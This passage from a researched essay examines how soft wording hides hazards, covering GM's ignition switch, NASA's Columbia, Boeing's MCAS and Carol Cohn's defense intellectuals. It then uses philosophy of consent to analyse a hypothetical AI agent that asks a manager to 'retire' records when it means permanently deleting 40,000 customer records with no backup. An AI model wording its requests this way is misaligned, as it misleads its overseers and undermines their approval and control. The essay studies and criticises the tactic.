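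Soft terms could also become too well known. In 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had an SS statistician replace "special treatment" in a report with wording about transporting Jews to the Russian East, evidently because the original term had become too revealing.

Arendt's claim about what officials were thinking is an interpretation, and Eichmann had a strong reason to present himself as a clerk absorbed in official language. Soft wording may have made participation easier for some officials, but the killing did not depend on it, and many took part even when their leaders spoke plainly. In October 1943, Himmler told SS generals at Posen that he would speak frankly for once, then referred to the extermination of the Jewish people, and they continued to serve him.

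Carol Cohn, an American academic, observed a milder form of the same habit from the inside. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) recounts her time at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy and the year she then spent among the people who taught it. They used terms they all understood, such as "clean bombs", which release relatively more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and "countervalue attacks", which means burning cities.

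Cohn learned the language to argue with the strategists and was surprised to enjoy it. The words were quick to say and made her feel in control. They described nuclear war from the position of those using the weapons, so she could talk for a long time without thinking about the people being bombed. When she went back to ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or naive. As she became more fluent, she found it harder to express her own objections, because the vocabulary dealt with what weapons do to other weapons and had few ways to talk about people.

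This is one person's account of one institution, and she arrived already opposed to much of what she heard there. The strategists may have thought about the victims more than they told her. Her experience is still useful evidence, because the terms affected her even though she knew what they meant and distrusted them from the start.

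## How did soft wording in companies and engineering keep hazards from the people deciding?

An engineer who finds a fault in a car or an aircraft rarely decides what to do about it. She reports it, a colleague summarises her report, and a committee or an executive decides, often without seeing the evidence. At each step somebody can choose milder words. Investigators documented such softening at General Motors, which sold cars with a dangerous ignition switch, at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and at Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice in five months. Unlike the CIA officers who planned to kill Castro, the people in these organisations did not mean to hurt anyone. Their soft words described a risk that the writers had often underestimated themselves.

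These cases probably make soft wording look more dangerous than it usually is, because nobody investigates how engineers described the faults in cars that never crashed. Each organisation also had other problems that could have led to bad decisions, including tight budgets, deadlines and missing data.

### The words GM discouraged

On 31 January 2008, General Motors (GM) held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. A dozen of the slides explained how to write about faults. They became public in 2014 in an exhibit to the *Consent Order*, a settlement between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

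One slide listed nearly 70 "judgment words" for engineers to avoid in reports and presentations, and another offered replacements. The list included "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "safety", which are ordinary words for things engineers are supposed to look for. It also included some that would look odd in any engineering report, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque".

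| Discouraged word | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |

"Broke and separated 10 mm" is better than "failed" because the reader learns what happened to the part. "Does not perform to design" is less informative than "defect" because it covers both a glovebox that rattles and a steering column that snaps. It can also be wrong, since a part may perform exactly to a bad design and still be dangerous. "Has potential safety implications" presents a finding as only a possibility.

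Other slides from the same session show why it matters whether the writer mentions the consequence. One has the mild title "Accelerator Pedal Potential Restriction", but the text underneath explains that the pedal may not return to idle when the driver lifts their foot, a danger any reader would understand. Another describes roof lining that may lack "sufficient energy absorption capability" and gives the effect as a possible failure to meet a federal standard. A manager who didn't know the standard would not learn that passengers might hurt their heads in a crash.

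### Fact, opinion and fear of lawsuits

GM's trainers reasonably argued that technical wording can be more accurate. They told engineers to stick to facts and leave out speculation and judgmental adjectives. They compared comments from employees who had driven company cars. One driver wrote, "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". Another wrote that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. Only the comment about the wipers gives an engineer something to investigate. The trainers thought 34% of the safety-related comments from a ten-week period contained inappropriate language.

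However, the trainers' examples of unhelpful comments included "Dangerous... almost caused accident". The near crash is a fact, and probably the one a manager most needs when deciding how urgently to act. A good report would include both the measurements and the near miss. By treating severity as a matter of opinion, the trainers encouraged engineers to leave out the near miss.

Strong words can also be technical terms. In aviation, a "catastrophic" failure is one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board, and designers have to show that it is extremely improbable. Replacing the word with "condition" would make an engineer's report less precise. GM's list of words to avoid included both "catastrophic" and "critical".

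The trainers were also worried about lawsuits. They warned engineers that other people could take their words out of context, and asked them to imagine seeing those words in a newspaper. They quoted two memos from other car companies. In one, which lawyers had used at a trial, a DaimlerChrysler safety manager warned that a survey could give "product liability credence" to a hypothesis the company had "long ignored". In the other, a Ford engineer recommended a campaign to fix vehicles with painted door handles.

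Neither memo uses lurid adjectives, and the Ford engineer's recommendation is factual. The memos were embarrassing because they suggested that people inside the companies had known about a possible hazard, and calmer wording would not have changed that. A company can keep such a memo out of court only if its employees don't write down what they know.

The fear of lawsuits was understandable, since a jury might punish a company because an engineer wrote "deathtrap" about a fault that turned out to be minor. The trainers also told engineers to make sure any risks they identified were dealt with, so they don't seem to have wanted risks hidden. But fear of lawyers seems to have kept information out of the record in other ways too. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, an internal investigation found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed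 GM's lawyers didn't want any.

David Friedman, who was then running the regulator NHTSA, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that engineers and investigators need words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related" to warn the people above them when they suspect a problem.

The words "defect" and "safety" also matter legally. Under American law, a manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA once it determines that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who writes "safety defect" therefore prompts managers to ask whether they have to report it, while writing that a part "does not perform to design" raises the question less directly.

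In the settlement, GM agreed that its new training would disavow statements "diluting the safety message", like some in the slides. It admitted notifying NHTSA too late, but not that the slides had caused the delay. Friedman said only that the training "could have compounded" GM's other problems.

### How GM classified the stalling fault

The fault that led to the settlement was in the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars. The key turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't deploy in a crash.

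GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken about ten years to recall the cars. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told a Senate committee that GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start but didn't consider them a safety issue. According to his report, as quoted by GM Authority (2014), they saw the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience".

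Classifying the switch as an inconvenience rather than a safety defect let GM's committees ask whether fixing it was worth the money, when they would otherwise have had to ask how soon they could fix it. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), quotes GM's conclusion in 2005 that none of the solutions was "an acceptable business case". Committee member Diana DeGette said GM's documents put the extra cost at 57 cents.

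Valukas told the senators that the engineers focused on cost because they hadn't understood that the problem was a safety defect. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes his conclusion that the classification directly affected how urgently people treated the problem.

But "customer convenience" may not have been a euphemism, because these engineers apparently believed the fault was only a nuisance. They didn't know that turning the key to "accessory" switched off the airbags, and telling them to use plainer words would not have corrected that.

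The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this account in a letter to Valukas, accusing him of leaving out documents which showed that GM's most senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, "customer convenience" is much harder to excuse. The description is strange in any case, because a driver who loses power steering and power brakes in traffic is in danger even if the airbags work.

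### Deleting "stall"

The evidence that GM employees chose soft wording deliberately is stronger for their messages to dealers. In February 2005, GM sent dealers a notice explaining that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident. Anton Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that this notice mentioned the potential for a "stall". Later that year, GM drafted a service bulletin on the same fault that also mentioned stalling, but GM's product investigators removed the word.

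CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) explains why GM cut the word "stall" from a bulletin. The quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car instead of issuing a bulletin. Other employees said the word might attract NHTSA's attention. The final bulletin warned that the driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition" because turning the key took too little "torque/effort".

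This is more accurate than "stall" in one respect, because it identifies the cause. But it leaves out the effect on a moving car, so readers might imagine a driver nudging the key while parked.

The deletion also made the bulletin harder for mechanics to find. Dealership mechanics looked up bulletins in a GM database, and Valukas pointed out that they had to find this one without searching for "stall". He concluded, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), that "the odds were not with the consumer". Even a mechanic who understood the fault could have missed the recommended repair, a key insert that reduced the pull of heavy key rings. According to DeGette, only a little over 500 customers received one. Better wording alone might not have raised that number much, because GM sent the bulletin to dealers and didn't tell drivers about it.

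### What plain wording could not have fixed

GM's top managers heard little about the danger, mostly because people left it out. A 2009 presentation to the chief executive at the time discussed the stalling fault only in terms of cutting warranty costs. CNNMoney reports that it didn't mention accidents, deaths or airbags. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) reports that Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014, agreed with Valukas that employees had kept critical information from senior management.

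Other failures had nothing to do with soft wording. The engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one in 2006 but kept the old part number, so investigators spent years wondering why newer cars with supposedly the same switch had fewer of these accidents. He later told them, falsely, that he had never changed the switch. They learned of the change in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them.

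NHTSA also missed the fault. It reviewed the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 and both times decided it had too little data for a formal investigation. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) points out that GM hadn't told the regulator about the switch. But in 2007 NHTSA staff already knew of 29 crashes and four deaths, so they had some reason to investigate even without hearing the word "stall" from GM.

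The training slides can't explain the early decisions either, because GM's engineers had rejected the repairs nearly three years before the session. At most, the slides show that GM had begun teaching an existing habit.

By 2012, some people at GM were describing the danger plainly. In September of that year, an engineer wrote in an email that the driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that "the airbags will not deploy". Internal slides that General Motors (2014) gave to Congress contain the same information, along with 23 allegations of airbags failing to deploy. They list a safety recall as a possible response and put the cost of new switches for the affected cars at $37.7 million.

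Even then, GM's committees didn't recommend a recall until December 2013, and the executives with the final say didn't agree to one until 31 January 2014. Friedman said somebody at GM had asked what the rush was. Euphemism doesn't easily explain this last delay, because the people responsible had a clear account of the danger.

GM recalled 2,190,934 cars in the United States and paid a $35 million penalty, the most the law allowed for its late notice. In April 2014, members of Congress spoke of at least 13 deaths. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) later reported 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

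Nobody can calculate how many of those people would have lived if the bulletin had used the word "stall". Soft wording probably mattered most in 2005, when a clearer bulletin might have alerted mechanics and the regulator. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* quotes Barra as saying that Valukas found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. That is compatible with the argument over 57 cents only if the engineers sincerely thought the problem was a nuisance rather than a hazard.

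### "Acceptable risk" at NASA

GM's list of words to avoid also included "Challenger", the name of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but engineers had found some eroded after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk.

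"Acceptable risk" sounds like the result of a calculation, but the phrase leaves out who accepted the risk, how large it was and whether the Challenger astronauts knew about it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because the cold made the boosters' rubber seals less flexible. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

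The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' objections or the recent history of O-ring problems. Managers lower down had accepted the risk, but the officials who gave final approval could hardly have done so, because nobody had described it to them.

In February 2003, NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle programme's safety staff had "frequently accepted critical risks" without any supporting analysis. Comparing the two accidents, the board wrote that NASA had again kept flying with a problem it knew about, this time insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank.

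### How foam became a familiar problem

Under NASA's design rules, the tank wasn't supposed to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but it lost foam on most flights. Engineers and managers sorted such problems into categories that affected what had to happen before the next launch. The definitions below are rough paraphrases, in simpler words, of those in the accident board's report.

| Category | Meaning |
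|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | A fault that staff must resolve, or show to be safe, before the next launch |
| In-family | A problem that staff have seen before, analysed and understood |
| Accepted risk | A threat that staff understand but cannot completely eliminate, and which they think unlikely to recur |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A threat that staff understand and that does not endanger the crew or the shuttle |

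Anyone who called the foam "in-family", an "accepted risk" or "no safety-of-flight issue" was claiming to understand it, but nobody at NASA knew exactly why large pieces came off or what damage one could do to the front edge of a wing. Like the adjective "routine", these labels added reassurance that the evidence didn't support. "In-family" also suggests that a problem is harmless because it is familiar, although people can see a problem many times without understanding it.

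In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster during a shuttle launch. Managers asked for a study of the cause but didn't classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, although they had used that category for earlier foam losses from the same part of the fuel tank. The next two shuttles, the second of which was *Columbia*, could therefore fly before the study was complete.

At the review before the first of those flights, a slide described the tank as safe to fly with "no new concerns". That may have been true, but it only compares the risk with that of earlier flights, which could already have been too dangerous. Linda Ham, who led the team of managers overseeing *Columbia*'s flight, wrote in an email while the shuttle was in orbit that this reasoning for flying had been "lousy", but the problem still did not become urgent to her.

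### The slides about *Columbia*'s wing

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. According to NASA (2011), a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the underside of the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and formed a team to work out how much damage it could have done.

Engineers assessing the foam strike on *Columbia* presented their results on 24 January. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that their method had usually overestimated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, so the true damage might be less than predicted. Small type near the bottom of the slide gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test debris as 3 cubic inches, so the piece that hit the shuttle was about 640 times as large as anything the engineers had test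 results for.

Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, criticised this slide in an analysis included in the board's report. He noted that "significant" or "significantly" appeared on it five times with different meanings. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that the astronauts' lives were in danger.

The slide weakens the case that technical wording is more accurate. It contains almost no emotional language and no words that would appear on a list of euphemisms, and the two volumes are the kind of measurement GM's trainers wanted. The writers probably weren't trying to soften anything. But most readers would have needed somebody to explain that the comparison made the tests nearly useless. A plainer title might have been "We do not know whether the foam made a hole in the wing".

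Ham's team had to decide whether to do anything about the strike, but they didn't go through the slides. Later that morning, they heard a short oral summary from Don McCormack, a manager who had attended the engineers' presentation. He said that the foam might have caused some heat damage but that nobody saw a safety-of-flight issue "yet", the one word in his summary that still conveyed the engineers' uncertainty. Ham left that uncertainty out and described this as more of a "turnaround issue", which meant repairs between flights.

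### Missing pictures and a deadline

The engineers needed better information as well as clearer wording. They had asked for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, but Ham stopped the requests because she couldn't find anyone who had formally declared the pictures mandatory. The engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they couldn't prove that need without already knowing the extent of the damage. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* mentions eight "missed opportunities" during the flight.

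One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the managers. Like the people at GM who took no notes, he knew how to describe the problem plainly but held back.

Schedule also influenced how managers treated the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes "intense schedule pressure" to deliver a module to the International Space Station by a fixed date. Classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly could have delayed launches, so managers had a reason to prefer a milder category that allowed them to keep flying. Wording and schedule are therefore difficult to treat as separate causes.

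When *Columbia* returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge. NASA later worked out, at the board's request, that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if managers had learned about the hole early enough. A plain warning would have helped only if it had persuaded Ham to get the pictures. It might not have, because she had told her team that they couldn't do much about damage in orbit.

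### "An addition to Speed Trim"

The Boeing case contains the clearest written evidence that people chose a description because they expected it to affect a decision. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

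In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. One email warned that emphasising it as "a new function" might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". That meant the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft, might examine it more closely, and pilots might need more training. The employees decided to keep saying "MCAS" inside the company but to describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that older 737s already had. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes the emails from the report of a 2020 congressional investigation.

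The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check the company's work on the FAA's behalf, so their job is partly to protect the regulator's interests. According to AirInsight, one of these representatives agreed with the decision not to emphasise MCAS as new.

Boeing could defend describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, and an engineer could honestly see it that way. Both systems moved the tail automatically, and their software ran on the same flight computers.

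The FAA and the pilots needed to know how MCAS behaved, including that it could push the nose down repeatedly and relied on a single sensor at a time. "An addition to Speed Trim" describes where MCAS belonged in the aircraft's software but not how it behaved. That description might be accurate enough for a programmer looking for the right file, but it leaves out nearly everything important to an official deciding how much pilots should know.

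### What else Boeing left out

In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. He called the result "catastrophic", the most serious word available to him. Four of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the result, but congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Failing to pass on this plain warning was more serious than the soft description.

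Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a label that would have meant a more thorough review. It asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of documents for pilots. Later changes allowed the software to move the tail much further and to operate at low speeds, but some FAA officials who decided on training didn't know this. A warning that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft.

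Employees had a financial reason to prefer the milder description, because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required training in a simulator. Soft wording was one of the ways they responded to that pressure. It's impossible to know what the FAA would have done if Boeing had called MCAS a new function. The employees who wrote the emails knew the regulator well and thought it might ask for more, but they could have been wrong. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and an international review of the approval process found that different officials had received only fragments of information about it, which made its importance hard to see.

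The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't neutral, but it quotes Boeing's own emails.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. Together the crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

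Between the two crashes, Boeing described MCAS to airlines by name and reminded pilots how to stop the tail from moving on its own. The second crash happened anyway, which suggests that the missing description was not the only problem. The aircraft still relied on one sensor, and the Ethiopian pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening.

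## When is approval of a softened description not consent to the act?

Suppose an AI agent maintains an online shop's customer database and needs a manager's permission to change it. The agent could ask to "retire unused records to free storage" or to "permanently delete 40,000 customer records that have no backup", and both could accurately describe the same job. If the manager approves the first request, the log records her approval and the agent deletes the records. Whether she consented to losing them depends on what she understood, and perhaps on what she would have said if she had understood more.

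### Consent to a description

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people always consent to an act under some description of it. Consent is like belief in this respect. A man may believe that his neighbour is kind without believing that the local tax inspector is kind, if he doesn't know they are the same woman. Likewise, the manager can consent to retiring unused records without consenting to the permanent deletion of 40,000 customer records. Philosophers call such attitudes "referentially opaque", because a true report of what someone believes or agrees to can become false when one true description is replaced with another.

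O'Neill adds that consent even to an accurate description of an act doesn't automatically extend to the act's logical implications, its consequences or its more specific features. In one of her examples, a patient agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would imply. The patient has consented to the test but not to receiving the bad news. O'Neill concludes that people give proper consent to "rather little".

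Taken strictly, her point would also undermine the plain wording, which leaves out the names of the 40,000 customers and the server that holds their records. But Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, accept that consent can't be fully specific and deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill says the best reason to take consent seriously is the assurance it gives that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. A description can give that assurance without being complete.

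The two requests leave out different things.

| What the manager might ask | "Retire unused records to free storage" | "Permanently delete 40,000 customer records that have no backup" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the records still exist? | Unclear | No |
| Could anyone restore them? | Not stated | Not from a backup |
| How many are there? | Not stated | 40,000 |
| Whose are they? | Not stated | Customers' |
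| Does anyone use them? | No | Not stated |
| Why do this? | To free storage | Not stated |

A manager who saw only the plain wording might refuse a sensible deletion of records that nobody had opened for fifteen years. But "unused" may be wrong, since an accountant might need the records once a year. The soft wording is worse mainly because it leaves out information about the loss itself, while the plain wording leaves out information about the reasons for it.

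### Facts that would have changed the answer

Tom Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, offers a way to tell which missing facts matter. He calls a feature of an act a deal-breaker if a person is unwilling, all things considered, to go along with an act that has it. He argues that when someone lies to get another person to have sex with them, the lie defeats that person's consent whenever it hides a deal-breaker. This includes lies about, say, one's job, which most people think are only a minor wrong. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, restate his view as two conditions, that the deception concerns the sexual encounter and that it concerns a deal-breaker.

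Part of his argument uses a non-sexual example. Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in Dougherty's apartment. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him her dog is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. When he finds the Chihuahua, Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed to let in a Great Dane.

Aisha would lack permission if Dougherty had said "no Chihuahuas". He argues that she also lacks it if he never said so but she knows how he feels about them, or if she isn't sure and lies in case he would refuse. An agent who writes "retire" in case the manager objects to "delete" acts much like Aisha in the last case. The Boeing employees who avoided calling MCAS "a new function" because they thought the regulator might ask for more did much the same.

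These examples rest on the idea that people give only the permission they intend, and that their intentions have limits they may never have thought about. Someone who plans to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies never crosses her mind. Likewise, the manager's permission can apply only if there is a backup, even if she doesn't write that condition down.

Dougherty and O'Neill seem to disagree about a manager who approves "retiring" records, thinking it means archiving them, but would have been just as happy to delete them. For Dougherty, the mistake doesn't affect her consent, because deletion was not a deal-breaker. On a strict reading of O'Neill, she never agreed to deletion, although she would have if asked. Dougherty's answer seems fairer to everyone afterwards, since the manager has lost nothing she wanted to keep. But it is little help to the agent beforehand,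 because the agent can't tell from her approval whether she would also accept deletion.

Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer another explanation of why deception can leave an act without consent. They think the deceived person has often given valid consent, but to a different act from the one that took place. In their view, the conventional meanings of words play a large part in determining which act the person agreed to. On this approach, the manager validly agreed to whatever "retire" ordinarily means among people who manage data. If it usually means moving records to an archive, she agreed only to archiving. If everyone at the shop uses it to mean deletion, it is harder to deny that she agreed to deletion, even if she misunderstood.

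### Trivial deal-breakers and material facts

One objection to Dougherty's test is that it lets trivial misdescriptions invalidate consent. Suppose the agent, hoping for quick approval, tells the manager that a job will take ten minutes when it will take twelve. The manager has a private rule against jobs longer than eleven minutes. She would have refused if she had known, so on Dougherty's view she hasn't consented, although few people would think the agent had done anything very wrong.

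Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that Dougherty's position applies well beyond sex, which he finds troubling because deception often smooths social life. He argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that people are right to treat some deceptions as more serious than others. *Not What I Agreed To* describes the same common intuition using four lies, each told to someone who would otherwise have refused sex. Many people would consider a lie about identity or a condom serious enough to amount to sexual assault, but would regard sex after a lie about someone's tastes as consensual.

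Dougherty can soften the objection. He counts an unwelcome fact as a deal-breaker only if knowing it would have changed the decision. If a man pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, the lie doesn't invalidate her consent to sex later that night unless she would have refused on learning his real opinion of the umbrella. Dougherty also holds that how wrong it is to act without consent depends on how important the right is, so leaving a Chihuahua in someone's apartment without consent is a much smaller wrong than having sex with someone without consent.

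Dougherty also discusses a case in which nobody lies. Candace stores some antique skis in Courtney's basement with her permission. Neither woman knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty argues that Courtney did not consent, though most people would say that Candace did nothing wrong. If Candace had known about Stalin and about Courtney's feelings, she would plainly have lacked permission. Consent depends on Courtney's state of mind, not Candace's, so he concludes that it was also missing in the original case. He agrees that Candace isn't to blame, because she has a good excuse.

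The legal idea of material information answers the objection better. A fact is material, roughly, if it would matter to the decision. Dougherty uses the term for whatever the deceived person herself considered relevant. He cites the legal scholar Jane Larson, who proposed letting victims of sexual fraud sue if the false statement "substantially influenced" their decision and they were justified in relying on it. But if materiality depends only on the person's own priorities, the eleven-minute rule is still material.

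English and Scottish courts use an outside standard for medical risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. By that test, the missing backup is material whoever the manager is. The extra two minutes are material only if she has told the agent about her rule or it has some other reason to know. Dougherty similarly says that someone with an unusual preference, such as a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces, may have a duty to mention it instead of expecting partners to ask.

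In the Montgomery case, an obstetrician did not warn a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The obstetrician said the woman would have asked for a caesarean if warned, which was a good reason to think the risk was material. Similarly, an agent who expects a manager to approve "retire" but refuse "delete" has grounds to think the difference matters to the manager.

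Dougherty would probably reject a reasonable-person test for consent to sex, because it lets other people decide which reasons for saying no are good enough. This objection is weaker in an office or a ministry. A shop manager, for example, decides on behalf of the shop, and she has much less right to follow her private dislikes in running it than in choosing sexual partners.

### When a fact is missing

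If the manager thought "retire" meant moving the records to cheaper storage, and would have refused to lose them, she did not consent to the deletion. The accounts of O'Neill, Dougherty, and Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa all support this conclusion, for different reasons. It holds even though each word of the request was true. O'Neill says that consent may fail to justify an act when the description is "economical with the truth", as well as when it is false.

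The manager's consent also doesn't depend on whether the agent was trying to mislead her, just as Courtney's doesn't depend on what Candace knew. Intentions matter for blame, but we can decide whether the manager agreed to lose the records without deciding whether a computer program can intend to deceive.

The shop might reply that she could have asked what "retire" meant, and that by not asking she tacitly accepted whatever it included. O'Neill thinks such arguments prove too much, because they imply that people consent to everything they don't protest. People stay silent because they haven't noticed something, because they are tired, or because objecting would have bad consequences for them. The CIA's head of security had little more than a nod as evidence that the director had approved a plot against Castro. A manager who clicks "approve" on the sixtieth request of the day may have given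 it even less thought.

Whether the manager consented to the deletion depends on what the manager understood "retire" to mean, even if agents are so well known for softened wording that the manager should have expected something worse. Dougherty argues similarly that a type of fraud may be so common that people expect it, but someone who falls for it still hasn't consented to it. He does allow that a false statement deceives nobody if nobody believes it, as in a bar where all the regulars tell tall stories. Likewise, an experienced database administrator who reads "retire" and thinks "delete, and I had better check the backups" understands that the records will go.

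### When only the tone is different

Now suppose the request has the same soft title, but the text underneath says the job will permanently delete 40,000 customer records and that no backup exists. The manager reads and understands all of this and approves, but she would have refused if the title had been "Permanently delete 40,000 customer records". People like her probably exist, because in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, a soft label for an offence still made readers more lenient after researchers had told them what it stood for.

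There is a good case that the manager has consented, because she knows what will happen, whose records it will affect, and that nobody can undo it. The title can't be a deal-breaker, because it is a feature of the document and not of the act. O'Neill's point about descriptions doesn't help her much either. Consent to one description fails to carry over to another mainly when a person doesn't realise that both fit the same act, and this manager does realise it. If a favourable tone could defeat consent, hardly any consent would survive. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing that 90 patients in 100 survive it has still consented, even if the surgeon didn't say that 10 die.

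It is also unclear which of her two answers is right. She might have refused the plain version only because "permanently delete" sounds frightening, even though the records were worthless. Some of the women who chose surgery for "noninvasive breast cancer" may have made a similar mistake.

One could argue that consenting to a deletion requires some understanding of how serious it is. A manager can repeat that 40,000 records will disappear and still not have thought about the customers who will call next month to ask about their guarantees. If the soft title is the reason she didn't think about them, it kept her from seeing how serious the deletion was, even though every fact was on the page.

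One could also argue that the manager's consent was informed but not free. O'Neill says that manipulation defeats consent, and that writers on consent need to consider subtler ways of steering people than outright deceit and threats. If the writer chose "retire" because he expected the manager to refuse if he said "delete", she might fairly feel manipulated when she finds out. Unlike the argument from missing facts, this one depends on why the writer chose the words. A writer who always says "retire", without expecting it to influence anybody, hasn't manipulated her, even though her answer would be the same.

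On balance, someone who approves deleting records under a softened title has probably consented, because otherwise consent would depend on a neutral wording that nobody can identify. But their approval is a weak justification for the deletion if they would have refused it under a different title. The agent can check by showing them the plain wording and asking whether they still approve. If they don't, the agent should treat that as a refusal, because people can usually withdraw permission they have given. If the records have no backup, asking is useful only before the deletion.

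### When the principal would rather not know

A different manager suspects that "retire" means "delete". The shop has overspent on storage, and if she asked, she might have to refuse the request and find the money elsewhere. So she approves it without asking. When the customers complain, she says truthfully that nobody told her.

It would be odd to call her a victim of deception. She may not have consented to deletion in O'Neill's sense, since she never accepted that description of the job, but she can't use this as an excuse the way a misled manager could. Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, and criminal courts often treat it much like knowledge.

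The approver's share of the responsibility doesn't reduce the agent's, or that of the people who built and deployed it. Dougherty considers a swindler called Carlo, some of whose victims believe him partly because they want to. Carlo treats them just as badly as he treats the careful ones. Dougherty quotes the philosopher David Archard's warning against a "zero-sum picture of responsibility", in which blaming the victim more means blaming the offender less.

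Carlo's investors mostly risk their own money, but the manager is risking customers' records, and the customers haven't agreed to the deletion under any description. It is foolish for an investor to believe what he wants to believe, but someone whose approval is supposed to protect other people also fails them by doing so. The same is true of a minister who doesn't ask what "limited collateral damage" means, because other people will be under the bombs.

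A manager who approves a softened description without asking what it means may be avoiding the truth or may just be busy, and an investigator reading the log will see the same approval in both cases. It would help to know whether she had a particular reason to be suspicious, how easy it was to ask, and whether she gained anything by not knowing. If she had sixty requests to get through before lunch, whoever gave her that workload also bears some responsibility.

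This situation is harder to correct than an ordinary misunderstanding because the agent gets its approval, the manager gets deniability, and neither has a reason to complain. The customers, who might object, never see the request.

### How a small change in severity affects approvals

Soft wording that makes an act seem only slightly less serious can still change many decisions when a principal must approve or reject each plan and many plans are near the threshold for approval. The figures below illustrate this and are not estimates of what real managers do.

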